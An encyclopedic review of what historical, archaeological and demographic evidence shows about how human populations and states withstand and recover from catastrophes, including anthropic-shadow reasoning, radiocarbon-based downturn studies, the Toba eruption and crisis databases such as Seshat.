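# Human adaptability and catastrophe: what the historical record shows about how societies respond to sudden shocks

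## The claim that people adapt, and how it can be tested

Human adaptability to catastrophe is the capacity of people and societies to live through sudden large shocks, change how they do things in response, and rebuild. Archaeologists, historians, economists and epidemiologists study parts of it, mostly through past plagues, famines, wars and natural disasters. Over the last two decades, a smaller group of researchers has asked whether this history also holds lessons for disasters much larger than any on record, up to human extinction. Their answers differ widely, partly because they interpret the evidence differently and partly because they mean different things by survival.

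### The case for robustness

People live almost everywhere. According to Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, they left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago and had spread to Australia by 45,000 years ago, to the Arctic Ocean by 30,000, and almost to the southern tip of South America by 13,000. No other land vertebrate has as large a range. This flexibility seems to be older than the migration. Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, matched 479 dated layers from African archaeological sites with reconstructions of the climate at each place and time. They found that people increasingly used both forests and deserts from about 70,000 years ago, and that changes in the climate alone do not explain this.

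A wide geographic range protects a species because a disaster that ruins one habitat may leave another usable. An essay in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, argues that a large population and a varied diet also protect humans. If a pandemic or a nuclear war killed 99% of a population of 7.8 billion, 78 million people would remain, and they could eat thousands of kinds of plants and animals. People also change their behaviour far faster than evolution changes bodies, and the species has already survived more than 250,000 years of ice ages, eruptions, epidemics and wars.

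Boyd and his co-authors think that the speed of human adaptation comes mainly from learning from other people, much less from individual cleverness. Their best-known case is Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition, which set out in 1845 with a picked crew and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in territory where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a millennium, and every man died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dogs, and brought his crew home. This supports the case for robustness only up to a point, because if adaptability lies in knowledge that a population shares, a shock that breaks up the population can also destroy its ability to adapt.

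### The case against

Those who doubt the optimistic reading do not dispute that the species survived. They point to what survival cost.

| Shock | Population counted | Approximate share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1347–1351 | Europe | 30–60% |
| Epidemics in the Americas after 1492 | Indigenous peoples | 90%, over about a century |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | World | 1–5% |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | World | 3% |
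| COVID-19, 2020–2023 | World | 0.2–0.4% |

The figures for the Americas and for 1918 come from *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of what might kill everyone. The others are round numbers in general use. All of them are uncertain, and estimates of the influenza death toll alone range from 17.4 million to 100 million. The rows also cover different populations, so they do not form a ranking. The world total would hide most of what happened in the Americas, where nine in ten indigenous people could die while the world as a whole went on.

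Modern societies also depend on one another, and on distant suppliers, more than earlier ones did. A farming village in 1350 could lose half its people and still have its fields, seed and well. *Extinction of the human species* repeats a warning from the astronomer Martin Rees, who expects that a catastrophe that cut off power and food supplies would quickly make cities uninhabitable.

Future shocks may also be larger, or deliberate. Unlike an eruption, an attacker could search for the people who survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to kill all of humanity except its own few thousand members. It tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out attacks with nerve agent. Such groups are rare, but advances in biology are lowering the cost and skill needed to produce a dangerous pathogen.

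### Four things that can survive

Much of this disagreement disappears once people specify whether they mean the survival of individual lives, a state, an industrial civilisation (the network of power grids, factories, transport and specialist knowledge on which most people now depend for food and water), or the species. Most of a state's citizens can survive its fall and live under another government, and the species could outlast the loss of every state and power station. The essay in The Conversation concedes that survival "sets a pretty low bar", although it is optimistic about the species.

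Boyd and colleagues describe a small group that survived a shock but lost knowledge it needed. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older members of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, who knew how to make the group's most complex tools. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so the existing tools were lost too. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears), and the snow houses lacked the long entrances that keep in heat. The Polar Inuit remembered these things but could not make them. They could not hunt caribou, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and the population grew again.

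The Polar Inuit community survived but lost much of its technology. It had no state or industry to lose, but an industrial civilisation relies on its specialists in the same way, and has many more kinds of them. The Polar Inuit recovered with help from outsiders, the Baffin Islanders, and a catastrophe that struck everywhere might leave nobody able to give such help.

### Terms

A *shock* is a sudden event that kills people, destroys assets or cuts off supplies faster than normal adjustment can absorb. *Resistance* is how little a population or economy falls when the shock hits. *Recovery* is how far and how fast it returns towards its earlier level. *Adaptation* is a change in behaviour, technology or institutions that reduces the harm from this shock or the next one. A wooden town that burns down and rebuilds in brick has both recovered and adapted, while rebuilding in wood would only be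 recovery. Some papers use "resilience" to mean recovery, but *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions might best withstand a global disaster, uses it to cover resistance, recovery and adaptation.

*Buffers* are stocks, spare capacity or savings that give people time to respond after a shock. *Substitution* means replacing a missing input, supplier or food with another. *Excess deaths* are deaths above the number expected without the shock. They also include people who died because hospitals were full or food ran short.

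*Collapse* is the lasting loss of a society's government and of the systems that supply food, water and power, whether or not most people survive. A *global catastrophe* kills a large share of humanity, and forecasting studies usually set the threshold at 10% within a few years. *Extinction* is the death of all humans, though some forecasting studies count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. A global catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, distinguish between a humanity that returns to its earlier state and one that adapts to the new conditions and continues with a smaller population.

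### Selection effects and the anthropic shadow

A *selection effect* is a bias that arises when researchers can observe only some cases, such as those that left survivors or records. If plague killed everyone in a village, no one was left to write about it, so written accounts come disproportionately from places with survivors. Human extinction is the extreme case, because people could never find one in their own past.

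Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the historical record misleadingly reassuring. Their simplest model has two numbers. *P* is the chance that a catastrophe, say a giant volcanic eruption, happens in a given period, and *Q* is the chance that humanity survives it. If people are still there at the end of the period, the probability that the eruption happened is

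*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

Suppose an eruption has a probability *P* of 0.5, and people have a probability *Q* of 0.1 of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, the eruption strikes 500, and people survive on 50 of those. With the 500 planets that escaped, 550 are still inhabited, and only one in eleven of these has an eruption in its past. Inhabitants who took that frequency for the true risk would estimate it at 9% when it is 50%, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. With *Q* at 0.01 the factor is about 50, and it grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. The three authors conclude that people should place "no confidence" in estimates from history for events certain to kill everyone.

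They apply this to hazards whose frequency scientists infer mainly from traces on Earth, such as old craters and ash beds. Evidence from beyond Earth can avoid this problem. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) used the ages of planets, on the grounds that Earth would be unlikely to have formed as late as it did if events that sterilise whole regions of space were common. According to Ćirković and colleagues, the result puts the rate of one such event, a collapse of the quantum vacuum, below one in a billion per year within the Milky Way.

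Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 is the ratio of a known risk of 1/2 to the frequency of 1/11 that survivors should expect to find at that risk. Real people know the frequency and have to estimate the risk. They must therefore also take into account their own survival, which is evidence that the risk was low.

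A small calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a species has lived through eleven periods with exactly one eruption, and *Q* is still 0.1. Was the risk per period 1/2 or 1/11?

- Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the risk was 1/11.
- Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the risk was 1/2. This is the anthropic shadow at work.
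- Together the evidence favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1.

Someone who tossed a coin of unknown bias eleven times and saw one head would favour a 1/11 chance of heads over 1/2 by the same ratio. The lethality of the eruptions does not affect the ratio, because once the number of eruptions is fixed, the chance of surviving them does not depend on how often eruptions occur.

Thomas argues that the long survival of the species counts as evidence, even though survivors could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian studying Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have found a dead planet, so on finding a living one it would take the frequency of eruptions at face value. People on Earth have the same facts, so they should draw the same conclusion. Thomas acknowledges that the weak point is the assumption that one should match one's beliefs to the known odds even when the outcome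 affects how many observers ever exist. Philosophers dispute that assumption, but Thomas still seems right about dangers that recur over a long record.

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the length of human survival to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate *μ*, so that the chance of lasting *t* years is *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>. At a rate of 1 in 14,000, a species would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, the minimum age of *Homo sapiens*. They conclude that the yearly risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. They also tested for the anthropic shadow by supposing that a species must first develop the ability to study its own past. If that ability arises through a single chance step,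 however slowly, the bounds change by less than a factor of two. The bounds fail only if the ability needs a long and almost fixed time to appear, which they find implausible. On Thomas's account, even this correction was unnecessary.

### Beyond the largest shock on record

The same calculation covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history, and no argument about observers can remove that limit. It does not cover nuclear weapons, which have existed for only a tiny part of the past 200,000 years. To illustrate the difference, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite John F. Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year would still have been more than four times their most cautious bound on the annual risk from all natural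 causes combined.

The size of past shocks also limits what they can show. No shock in the table killed a tenth of humanity within a few years, with the possible exception of the Black Death, whose toll outside Europe is uncertain. Recovery from a loss of 3% is weak evidence about recovery from a loss of 50%, because the larger loss might include the things that made recovery possible, such as working farms, trained people and unharmed neighbours. Damage also need not grow in proportion to deaths. For example, a power grid can keep running after losing a few of its engineers but can stop altogether after losing most of them.

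In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that the probability of such events is hard to estimate because some are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and several may happen together and make one another worse. For example, a world that had just fought a nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. For dangers without precedent, researchers rely mainly on the judgement of experts, who also have little evidence.

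### Correlated failure

Much of the case for robustness rests on dispersal. *Civilisation resilience*, a short profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a catastrophe would leave many groups of survivors, and that some would probably find a way to live even if others died out. Having more groups raises the chance that at least one survives, as long as they succeed or fail independently. The argument is weaker if there is *correlated failure*, in which many groups or systems fail at once from the same cause and so cannot rescue one another.

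Most disasters in the historical record were local and left other regions unaffected. Jehn and colleagues reviewed disasters that could affect much of the world at once. Soot from a nuclear war, or sulphur from a very large eruption, would dim sunlight and cut harvests worldwide. A geomagnetic storm or a coordinated cyberattack could bring down electricity grids on several continents, and travellers can spread a pandemic between countries. Jehn and colleagues drew on 152 documents and found no place that is resilient to all of these dangers. Australia did best overall, but it would still need continued trade and international cooperation.

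An island can close its border to keep out a virus, but it may then go without the fuel, spare parts and medicines it used to import. Maher and Baum expect that survivors of a global catastrophe might live in small communities cut off from world trade, and would have to rebuild with whatever knowledge and materials each community had.

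## Archaeological evidence on population declines and recoveries

There are no censuses for most of human history, so archaeologists count what people left behind to find out how often populations shrank and whether they grew back. When they compare whole regions over thousands of years, they mostly count radiocarbon dates.

### How dates stand in for people

Living things absorb carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die. Laboratories date old charcoal, bone or seeds by measuring how much carbon-14 remains. A larger population lights more fires and leaves more rubbish, so it should leave more material to date. Archaeologists therefore use the number of dated samples to estimate changes in population, an approach they call "dates as data".

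The amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied over time, so researchers must calibrate each measurement against a standard curve. This gives a range of possible calendar years, with a probability for each. They then add the probabilities for all the samples from a region. The resulting curve, called a *summed probability distribution*, rises in periods with many dates and falls in periods with few.

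The curve does not show how many people there were, and it tracks changes in population only if many assumptions hold. Becerra-Valdivia, Leal-Cervantes and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in sample processing within radiocarbon dating*, list 14, including that sites of all periods survive equally well. Survival varies a great deal. In one project, only about 12% of the bones tested from warm southern Iberia were fit for dating, compared with about 50% from the cooler north. For this reason, *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026), which uses 2,083 dates from Colombia, treats them as a sign of the level of human activity. Dates alone cannot distinguish more people from the same people working harder or using a site more often.

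### A comparison of 154 downturns

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compares such curves from 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years. For each region, the researchers fitted a model of steady exponential growth and simulated the range of curves it could produce. They counted a downturn wherever the real curve stayed below that range for more than ten years. A downturn is therefore a shortfall against expected growth, and usually but not always an absolute decline.

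The researchers found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. Of these, 47 lasted 50 years or less and 29 lasted more than 500. The researchers could not identify a cause for 65 of the 154. Among the rest, environmental causes were the most common, above all drought.

Two scores describe each downturn. Let *b* be the height of the curve at the start, *x* its lowest point and *e* its height at the end. Then

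resistance = 1 − 2(*b* − *x*) / (*b* + (*b* − *x*))

recovery = 2(*b* − *x*) / ((*b* − *x*) + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

Riris and colleagues call the recovery score "resilience". Suppose a region starts at 100, falls to 60 and ends at 90. The loss is 40, so resistance is 1 − 80/140, or 0.43. The remaining gap is 10, so recovery is 80/50 − 1, or 0.60. A resistance of 1 would mean no fall, and a recovery of 1 would mean a return to the starting level.

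The scores are easy to misread. Riris and colleagues report that population fell by more than half in about a third of the downturns, but they state this in terms of the resistance score, where 0.5 corresponds to a fall of only one third. The recovery score treats a population above the baseline the same as one equally far below it, so a region that ended at 110 would score the same 0.60 as one that ended at 90, and one that ended at 150 would score below zero. Eleven downturns in central China, Korea and the Caribbean did have negative scores, which the researchers interpret as unusually fast recoveries.

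The median recovery score was 0.64, which for a population still below its starting level means regaining a little under four-fifths of its loss. In 86% of cases the curve was still below its starting level when the downturn ended, often because another downturn soon followed.

Riris and colleagues' main finding is that populations with more frequent downturns fell less in each one and recovered more fully. The frequency of downturns accounted for 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% of the variation in recovery, and it was the only explanatory variable that their selection procedure kept. Farmers and herders had more downturns than people who lived by other means. The researchers conclude that the spread of farming made populations more vulnerable, but that repeated exposure to downturns also made them better at coping.

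Riris explained the proposed mechanism to Live Science in *30,000 years of history reveals that hard times boost human societies' resilience*: some groups do better in a crisis because of luck, or because they have a useful technology, practice or institution, and they are then more likely to pass it on. This is plausible and fits what Boyd and his co-authors argue about learning from others, but the paper offers it only as speculation. The researchers recorded whether a culture visibly changed during or after each downturn, but their final models of resistance and recovery did not include that variable.

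### Is the correlation built in?

Riris and colleagues measured frequency in an unusual way, dividing each downturn's running number within its region (first, second, third and so on) by its length. The fifth downturn in a region scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 500. The result differs from the rate at which downturns occurred. The Cape region of South Africa had 17 downturns in 9,950 years, or about 1.7 per thousand years, but its reported median frequency is 2.41 on a logarithmic scale. That is about 11 per thousand years if the logarithms are natural, and far more if they are base ten.

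The choice matters because short downturns have less time to become deep. For example, two populations might both shrink by 0.5% of their original size each year and then grow back at the same speed. If one shrinks for 20 years and the other for 100, they lose 10% and 50%, which gives them resistance scores of 0.82 and 0.33. If each downturn was the fifth in its region, their frequency scores are 125 and 25. The population with the higher frequency score looks more resistant, although both regions had the same number of downturns and neither population learned anything from them.

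Part of the correlation is therefore probably an artefact, at least for resistance, though it is unclear how much. A better test would count the downturns in a fixed period before each new one, which is possible because the data and code are public.

Another problem is that Riris and colleagues included only regions where earlier studies had found significant downturns. This excluded any region whose people had withstood every shock. Such regions would have combined high resistance with infrequent downturns, the opposite of the reported pattern.

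Heaton, Al-assam and Bard (2025), in *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation*, argue that the summed distributions underlying this work are not statistically valid and that archaeologists should stop using them. Irregularities in the calibration curve can create peaks and dips unrelated to population, and in simulations the sums failed to reproduce the known population. Archaeologists also tend to date the first and last traces of a culture, which can look like population growth at both ends. Riris and colleagues knew of some of these problems and used a Bayesian method to decide which dips were significant, but they still measured the depth of each dip on the summed curve. They argue that calibration errors add noise but are unlikely to be related to the other variables. That is less convincing for the frequency of downturns, because false dips would tend to be short and shallow, so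 they would raise the count of downturns and also make the population look resistant.

Even if the finding holds, it mostly concerns slow declines rather than sudden shocks. The downturns lasted a median of 98 years, and nobody knows what started many of them. The historian Dagomar Degroot, who was not involved in the study, called the paper important but told Live Science that these preindustrial societies might have little in common with the modern world.

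### When people fail together

A study of census records suggests that cooperation can make societies more vulnerable to collapse. Hamilton and Walker (2025), in *Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse*, collected about 1,580 population counts for 228 Indigenous groups in Brazil, dating from 1749 to 2023. They used these to calculate 1,353 growth rates and compared how much the rates varied in groups of different sizes. They define collapse as a drop below the size from which a population can recover, not the fall of a government.

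If births and deaths were independent, individual luck would average out in larger groups. The volatility of a group's growth rate would be proportional to *N*<sup>−1/2</sup>, where *N* is the number of people, so a group 16 times as large would be a quarter as volatile. Hamilton and Walker found that volatility was roughly proportional to *N*<sup>−1/4</sup>, which makes the larger group half as volatile.

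Their explanation is *demographic synchrony*: people in the same group tend to do well or badly at the same time. They share food, use the same land and catch the same diseases. In their model the variance of the growth rate is

(*s*² / *N*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

where *s*² is the variance of one person's contribution and *ρ* is the correlation between any two people. With *ρ* at zero, only the first factor matters and size brings stability quickly. But a small correlation goes a long way. By Hamilton and Walker's estimate, a community of 400 behaves like about 20 independent people, and in the formula a *ρ* of just under 0.05 is enough to produce that. They also estimate that a population that would need 100 members to persist if their fates were independent might need 10,000 when they are correlated.

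Hamilton and Walker inferred the correlation from the volatility and did not measure it directly. Other things could produce the same pattern, such as census errors that stay at, say, 10% regardless of group size. Many of the groups had also been through epidemics after contact with outsiders, and on average they were growing by about 3% a year, so they were not in a normal state. The extension to empires and modern economies is a hypothesis. Larger groups were still more stable than smaller ones, but by less than the standard theory predicts.

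This does not directly contradict Riris and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Both could be right if the habits that help people through frequent small shocks also make them more likely to suffer together in a rare large one. Food sharing can save a household whose harvest fails, but it helps much less when every harvest fails.

Riris and colleagues mention an adaptation that had this kind of hidden drawback. The Norse settlers of Greenland, whose colony ended in the fifteenth century, shifted to a narrow diet of seafood. This would have looked like a success in its first decades because it reduced the immediate danger from crop failure, but it made the settlers more vulnerable to the long cooling of the North Atlantic.

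Populations across a whole region can also grow and shrink together. *Human Paleodemography and Paleoecology of the North Pacific Rim* (Fitzhugh, Brown and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 population curves from Alaska, Hokkaido and the Kuril Islands over the last 5,000 years. Earlier work had found that neighbouring populations in the northeast Pacific fluctuated together, and that populations across the ocean tended to shrink when these grew and grow when these shrank. The larger sample strengthened the evidence for this opposite movement. Slow changes in the supply of fish and sea mammals might explain it, as might trade and epidemics that reached Asia before Alaska. These curves also rest on radiocarbon dates, so the same doubts apply. If the pattern is real, neighbours would often have been in trouble at the same time, and the people doing well would have lived too far away to help.

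### The Toba eruption

About 74,000 years ago, the volcano Toba, on Sumatra, produced what was probably the largest eruption humans have lived through. In the 1990s, some scientists proposed that it caused a volcanic winter of about six years and nearly wiped out our species. If they were right, it is the closest known case to a test of whether humans can survive a global catastrophe.

At Pinnacle Point, on the south coast of South Africa, archaeologists found microscopic glass from the Toba eruption in a rock shelter where people had lived, and at an open-air site about nine kilometres away. The glass probably fell within about two weeks, so it marks the eruption far more precisely than ordinary dating could. *Humans thrived in South Africa through the Toba eruption* (2018) reports that people lived there before, during and after it. However, this coast was unusually rich in food. Arizona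 State University's *Research shows humans thrived through Toba super-volcanic eruption* (2018) notes that shellfish would have suffered less than inland plants and animals, and that coasts like this one may have been refuges.

To study conditions inland, Chad Yost and colleagues examined plant remains and charcoal in Lake Malawi mud from before and after the Toba eruption (*Subdecadal phytolith and charcoal records from Lake Malawi, East Africa*, 2018). Each sample covered about eight and a half years, according to *No Volcanic Winter in East Africa From Ancient Toba Eruption* (Jensen, 2018). Some mountain vegetation died, but the lowland plants showed no unusual change. Yost and colleagues also reviewed genetic studies and found no support for a population crash at that time.

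Samples of that length could blur an effect that lasted only a year or two. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, avoided this by studying Lake Chala, on the border of Kenya and Tanzania, where the mud forms separate layers each year. They found a drought of less than two years and estimate that the region cooled by about 0.5°C at most. They think the eruption probably had little effect on people in Africa. One reason may be that Toba released less sulphur, which dims sunlight, than many climate modellers had assumed.

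Places nearer the volcano may have fared worse, and Park and colleagues make an exception for areas buried in thick ash, such as parts of India. Yet Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, found evidence of people there before and after the eruption. In southeast Arabia, by contrast, *Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (2026) describes a gap in the record between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after it. Toba may have killed off the local population, but the gap lasts 20,000 years and could have many other causes.

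The Toba eruption therefore offers little support to either side of the debate about human robustness. It did not bring humans close to extinction, contrary to what pessimists once thought. But if Africa, where most people probably lived, cooled by half a degree for a year or two, their survival is not evidence that people could live through a real volcanic winter.

### A much older bottleneck

Genes may preserve traces of population crashes that left no archaeological record. A *bottleneck*, a period in which only a small number of people leave descendants, reduces the genetic variety of later generations. In 2023 Hu and colleagues estimated from the genomes of living people that human ancestors went through a bottleneck of about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Other geneticists dispute this, and some think the result is an artifact of the statistical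 method.

There was already some evidence for a decline around that time. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (2010) dates one to about 980,000 years ago, but it assumed a sudden drop from 100,000 to 10,000 breeding individuals and estimated only when it happened, so it does not confirm the much smaller figure. Signals this old are also easy to misread. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* describes an even earlier apparent bottleneck, 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago, as "likely to be an artifact", possibly because estimates of the age of mutations become less accurate that far back.

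Even if the bottleneck of 1,280 breeding individuals did happen, it would be a poor guide to recovery from a sudden shock, because it would have lasted more than 100,000 years and its cause is unknown. The number of breeding individuals is a statistical measure, usually well below the number of people alive. It also covers only the ancestors of people living today, so other groups could have existed and later died out. At most, the bottleneck would show that a small population can persist for a very long time, and we could detect this one only because it left descendants.

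### What recovery over a century means

The median downturn lasted about four generations before the population curve returned to its expected range, and even then most populations were below their starting level. A child born at the start of such a downturn would probably have spent their whole life in a shrinking or depleted community.

The curves also cannot show how people experienced the decline. A population that shrinks by 40% over 50 years loses about 1% a year, which could come from emigration and smaller families. If 40% died in a single winter, the curve might look much the same, because calibration spreads each date over decades or more. The curves cannot show whether the people who filled the region again were the survivors' descendants or newcomers.

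More precise methods have a similar limitation. Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, studied pollen in a bog at Slieveanorra, in the hills of northern Ireland, where layers of volcanic ash from known eruptions gave them unusually exact dates. They looked for signs that people had abandoned nearby farmland after the Black Death and three major famines, and found no lasting change after any of them. They conclude that the community either escaped these disasters or recovered within a generation. But pollen records land use, and each one-centimetre sample of peat covers about 18 years on average, so a family could have died and another taken over its fields within the period covered by a single sample.

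## Databases of states in crisis

Researchers can infer from radiocarbon curves that a population shrank, but not whether its government fell, whether its people fought a civil war, or what changed afterwards. Historians often know these things about states that left written records or well-studied ruins, and several research groups have compiled historians' accounts into databases large enough for statistical analysis.

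### Turning history into codes

Peter Turchin, who looks for general patterns in history, and his colleagues run one of the best-known databases, Seshat. Its crisis records cover periods when unrest, failing institutions or instability seemed to be growing compared with the previous 50 years or so. Coders read the literature on each crisis, consult specialists and answer a fixed list of questions. The public file of answers, *Crisis Consequences*, covers 15 outcomes, such as civil war or an epidemic, and six kinds of reform, such as wider voting rights. Each answer is present, absent, inferred present, inferred absent or unknown. The historian Daniel Hoyer, who leads the crisis work, explains in an essay on the website Resilience that "present" becomes 1 and "absent" becomes 0. Adding up the ones for the 15 outcomes gives the crisis a severity score.

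Two of the records show how much detail such a score loses. In the last years of China's Western Han dynasty, the regent Wang Mang poisoned the emperor, demoted members of the imperial family and survived several uprisings. Coders marked three outcomes as present: an assassination, an uprising and a loss of status among the elite. The Hohokam, farmers in what is now Arizona, abandoned their settlements between about 1350 and 1450, and their culture ended. Coders marked three outcomes for them, all related to population loss and fragmentation. If unknown answers count as zero, the two crises receive the same severity score, even though 17 of the 21 answers for the Hohokam are unknown and none are for the Han.

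The codes are also easy to misread. Monte Albán, a city in southern Mexico, ruled the Oaxaca Valley until the tenth century, when 15 to 20 smaller states, often at war with one another, replaced it. The city emptied, but the valley's population rose to its highest level yet, and coders marked "collapse" as absent. At Tiwanaku, near Lake Titicaca, people left the capital within a few decades and moved to better farmland. They did not die out, but coders marked "collapse" as present. The note on the Hohokam suggests that "collapse" here refers to population, not government.

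According to *Mapping out collapse research*, critics find this kind of history too simple and too focused on what is easy to measure. Its defenders reply that only large samples give reliable results. They have a point, since almost any theory of collapse fits some famous empire.

### Similar ways into crisis, different ways out

Hoyer, Holder and colleagues used these codes in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (2025) to compare 168 crises, from prehistory to the industrial age. They found that the outcomes were uncorrelated with one another and largely unpredictable, so there was no typical crisis. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, they report that a state's territory, religion, administrative size and date were little help in predicting what would happen to it.

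*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (Jehn, 2024) summarises the figures in the preprint. The researchers began with 250 cases and dropped those with too little data. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some lasted less than a year and others more than 200. About half involved a civil war, and about 5% ended in some kind of collapse. If the 5% counts only population collapses, it leaves out states like Monte Albán that broke up while their people stayed. Reform followed 65% of crises that involved a revolution and 23% of the others, but more severe crises did not lead to more reform.

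Jehn reports that crises did not become less severe over time, and that those of the last thousand years were, if anything, slightly worse than earlier ones. Severity should have fallen if states had learned to handle crises better. But this is weak evidence against learning, because better records could raise the scores of recent crises by including events, such as assassinations, that went unrecorded in earlier ones.

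Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Crises Averted*, compare the pattern to a gingko leaf, with a narrow stem leading into crisis and a broad fan of ways out. They describe three pressures that build up in the stem:

- Living standards fall for most people.
- More members of the elite compete for a limited number of powerful positions.
- The state runs short of money.

A riot, famine or assassination can set off a crisis. In sixteenth-century France, civil wars, famine and disease killed over three million people, and the ruling dynasty fell. At the other extreme, the city-states of Phoenicia came through the collapse of the Bronze Age kingdoms around them relatively unscathed.

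The evidence that crises have varied outcomes is stronger than the evidence that similar conditions lead to them. Hoyer writes that extreme inequality appears in nearly every major crisis, but most large premodern states were very unequal in calm periods too. To show that inequality leads to crisis, researchers would have to compare the years before crises with similar periods that no crisis followed. Turchin (2025), in *How Do Societies End “End Times”?*, argues that organised groups can steer a society towards a better outcome once a crisis arrives, but describes this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

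*Crises Averted* examines four states that avoided the worst outcomes of a crisis: early Republican Rome, nineteenth-century Britain and Russia, and the United States in the Progressive Era. In Rome, ordinary citizens first walked out of the city in protest in 494 BCE. Over the next two centuries, the ruling families gave them their own officials, forgave debts, ended debt bondage and redistributed land. Hoyer and colleagues think constant war helped, because the elite needed soldiers and victories supplied farmland taken from Rome's neighbours. Similar grievances returned in the second century BCE, and in 133 BCE a group of senators murdered the reformer Tiberius Gracchus, which began about a century of intermittent civil war.

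### Do states grow fragile with age?

Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) asked whether a state's risk of ending depends on how long it has already lasted. They used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study the risk of death at each age. If the yearly risk is constant, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed for natural extinction, a state's age makes no difference. At a risk of 0.5% a year, a new state and a 300-year-old one would each have a 61% chance of surviving the next century. Samuel Arbesman had found this constant risk in an earlier study of 42 empires. Others expect the risk to fall with age. *Theories and Models*, a survey of collapse theories, describes Nassim Taleb's view that the longer human projects, including civilisations, have lasted, the longer they can be expected to continue.

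Scheffer's team analysed 324 premodern states and found that the risk of collapse rose steeply over a state's first two centuries or so, then levelled off. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports a similar result from a second dataset of 291 societies from Seshat. Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, said in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that whether they bring a society down depends on its internal condition.

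The 324 states come from the Mortality of States dataset, which now covers more than 440. Kemp (2024) explains in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* that the start and end dates are the ones experts commonly accept, and that these experts rarely define an end. An end can be the loss of all political and economic institutions, a palace coup that brought in a new Chinese dynasty, or Rome's change from republic to empire. Kemp and a colleague left out 30 societies because their dates or their status as states were uncertain. These include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), three of the best-known cases in the debate about collapse.

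The selection of states may also exaggerate the effect of age. To enter the dataset, a state needed institutions that could work without a charismatic ruler. Kingdoms that collapsed when their founder died were therefore usually excluded, which makes young states look safer than they were. This could explain a low risk in the first few decades, but not a rise that continues for two centuries.

The result is compatible with the finding of Riris and colleagues that populations with frequent downturns coped better with later ones. A population can outlast many governments, so farmers may become better at surviving droughts while the states that tax them become more fragile.

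### Complexity or inequality

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered one explanation for growing fragility. Societies solve problems by adding officials, laws, armies and infrastructure. Each addition costs something to maintain, and societies tend to choose the most rewarding ones first. For example, a state's first thousand officials might organise canals that feed 100,000 more people, the next thousand might add enough for 20,000, and the third thousand might mostly supervise the others. Each group costs the same, so the return on each new one falls. Eventually the state spends nearly all its resources on maintaining what it already has and has no reserve for a new shock. Its taxpayers may then be better off in a simpler society.

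Tainter's main example is Rome. Captured treasure at first covered the cost of conquest, but once expansion stopped, the empire still had to pay for its army and long frontiers. Emperors put less silver in the coins and raised taxes. Jehn finds modest support for the theory in the crisis records, because crises in the second half of a state's life were slightly more severe. Growing inequality or exhausted soil would produce the same pattern, so the data cannot distinguish Tainter's explanation from these alternatives.

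Luke Kemp, who built the Mortality of States dataset, puts more weight on inequality in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapse over 5,000 years. "Goliath" is his word for a large hierarchy that rules through violence. According to Noema's *Humanity's Endgame*, Kemp thinks the features that make such states look strong, including autocracy and complexity, hide their weaknesses. Elites competing for status take control of land, public money and institutions. The majority grows poorer and loses its reasons to defend the state, which then falls to an invasion or drought it might once have survived.

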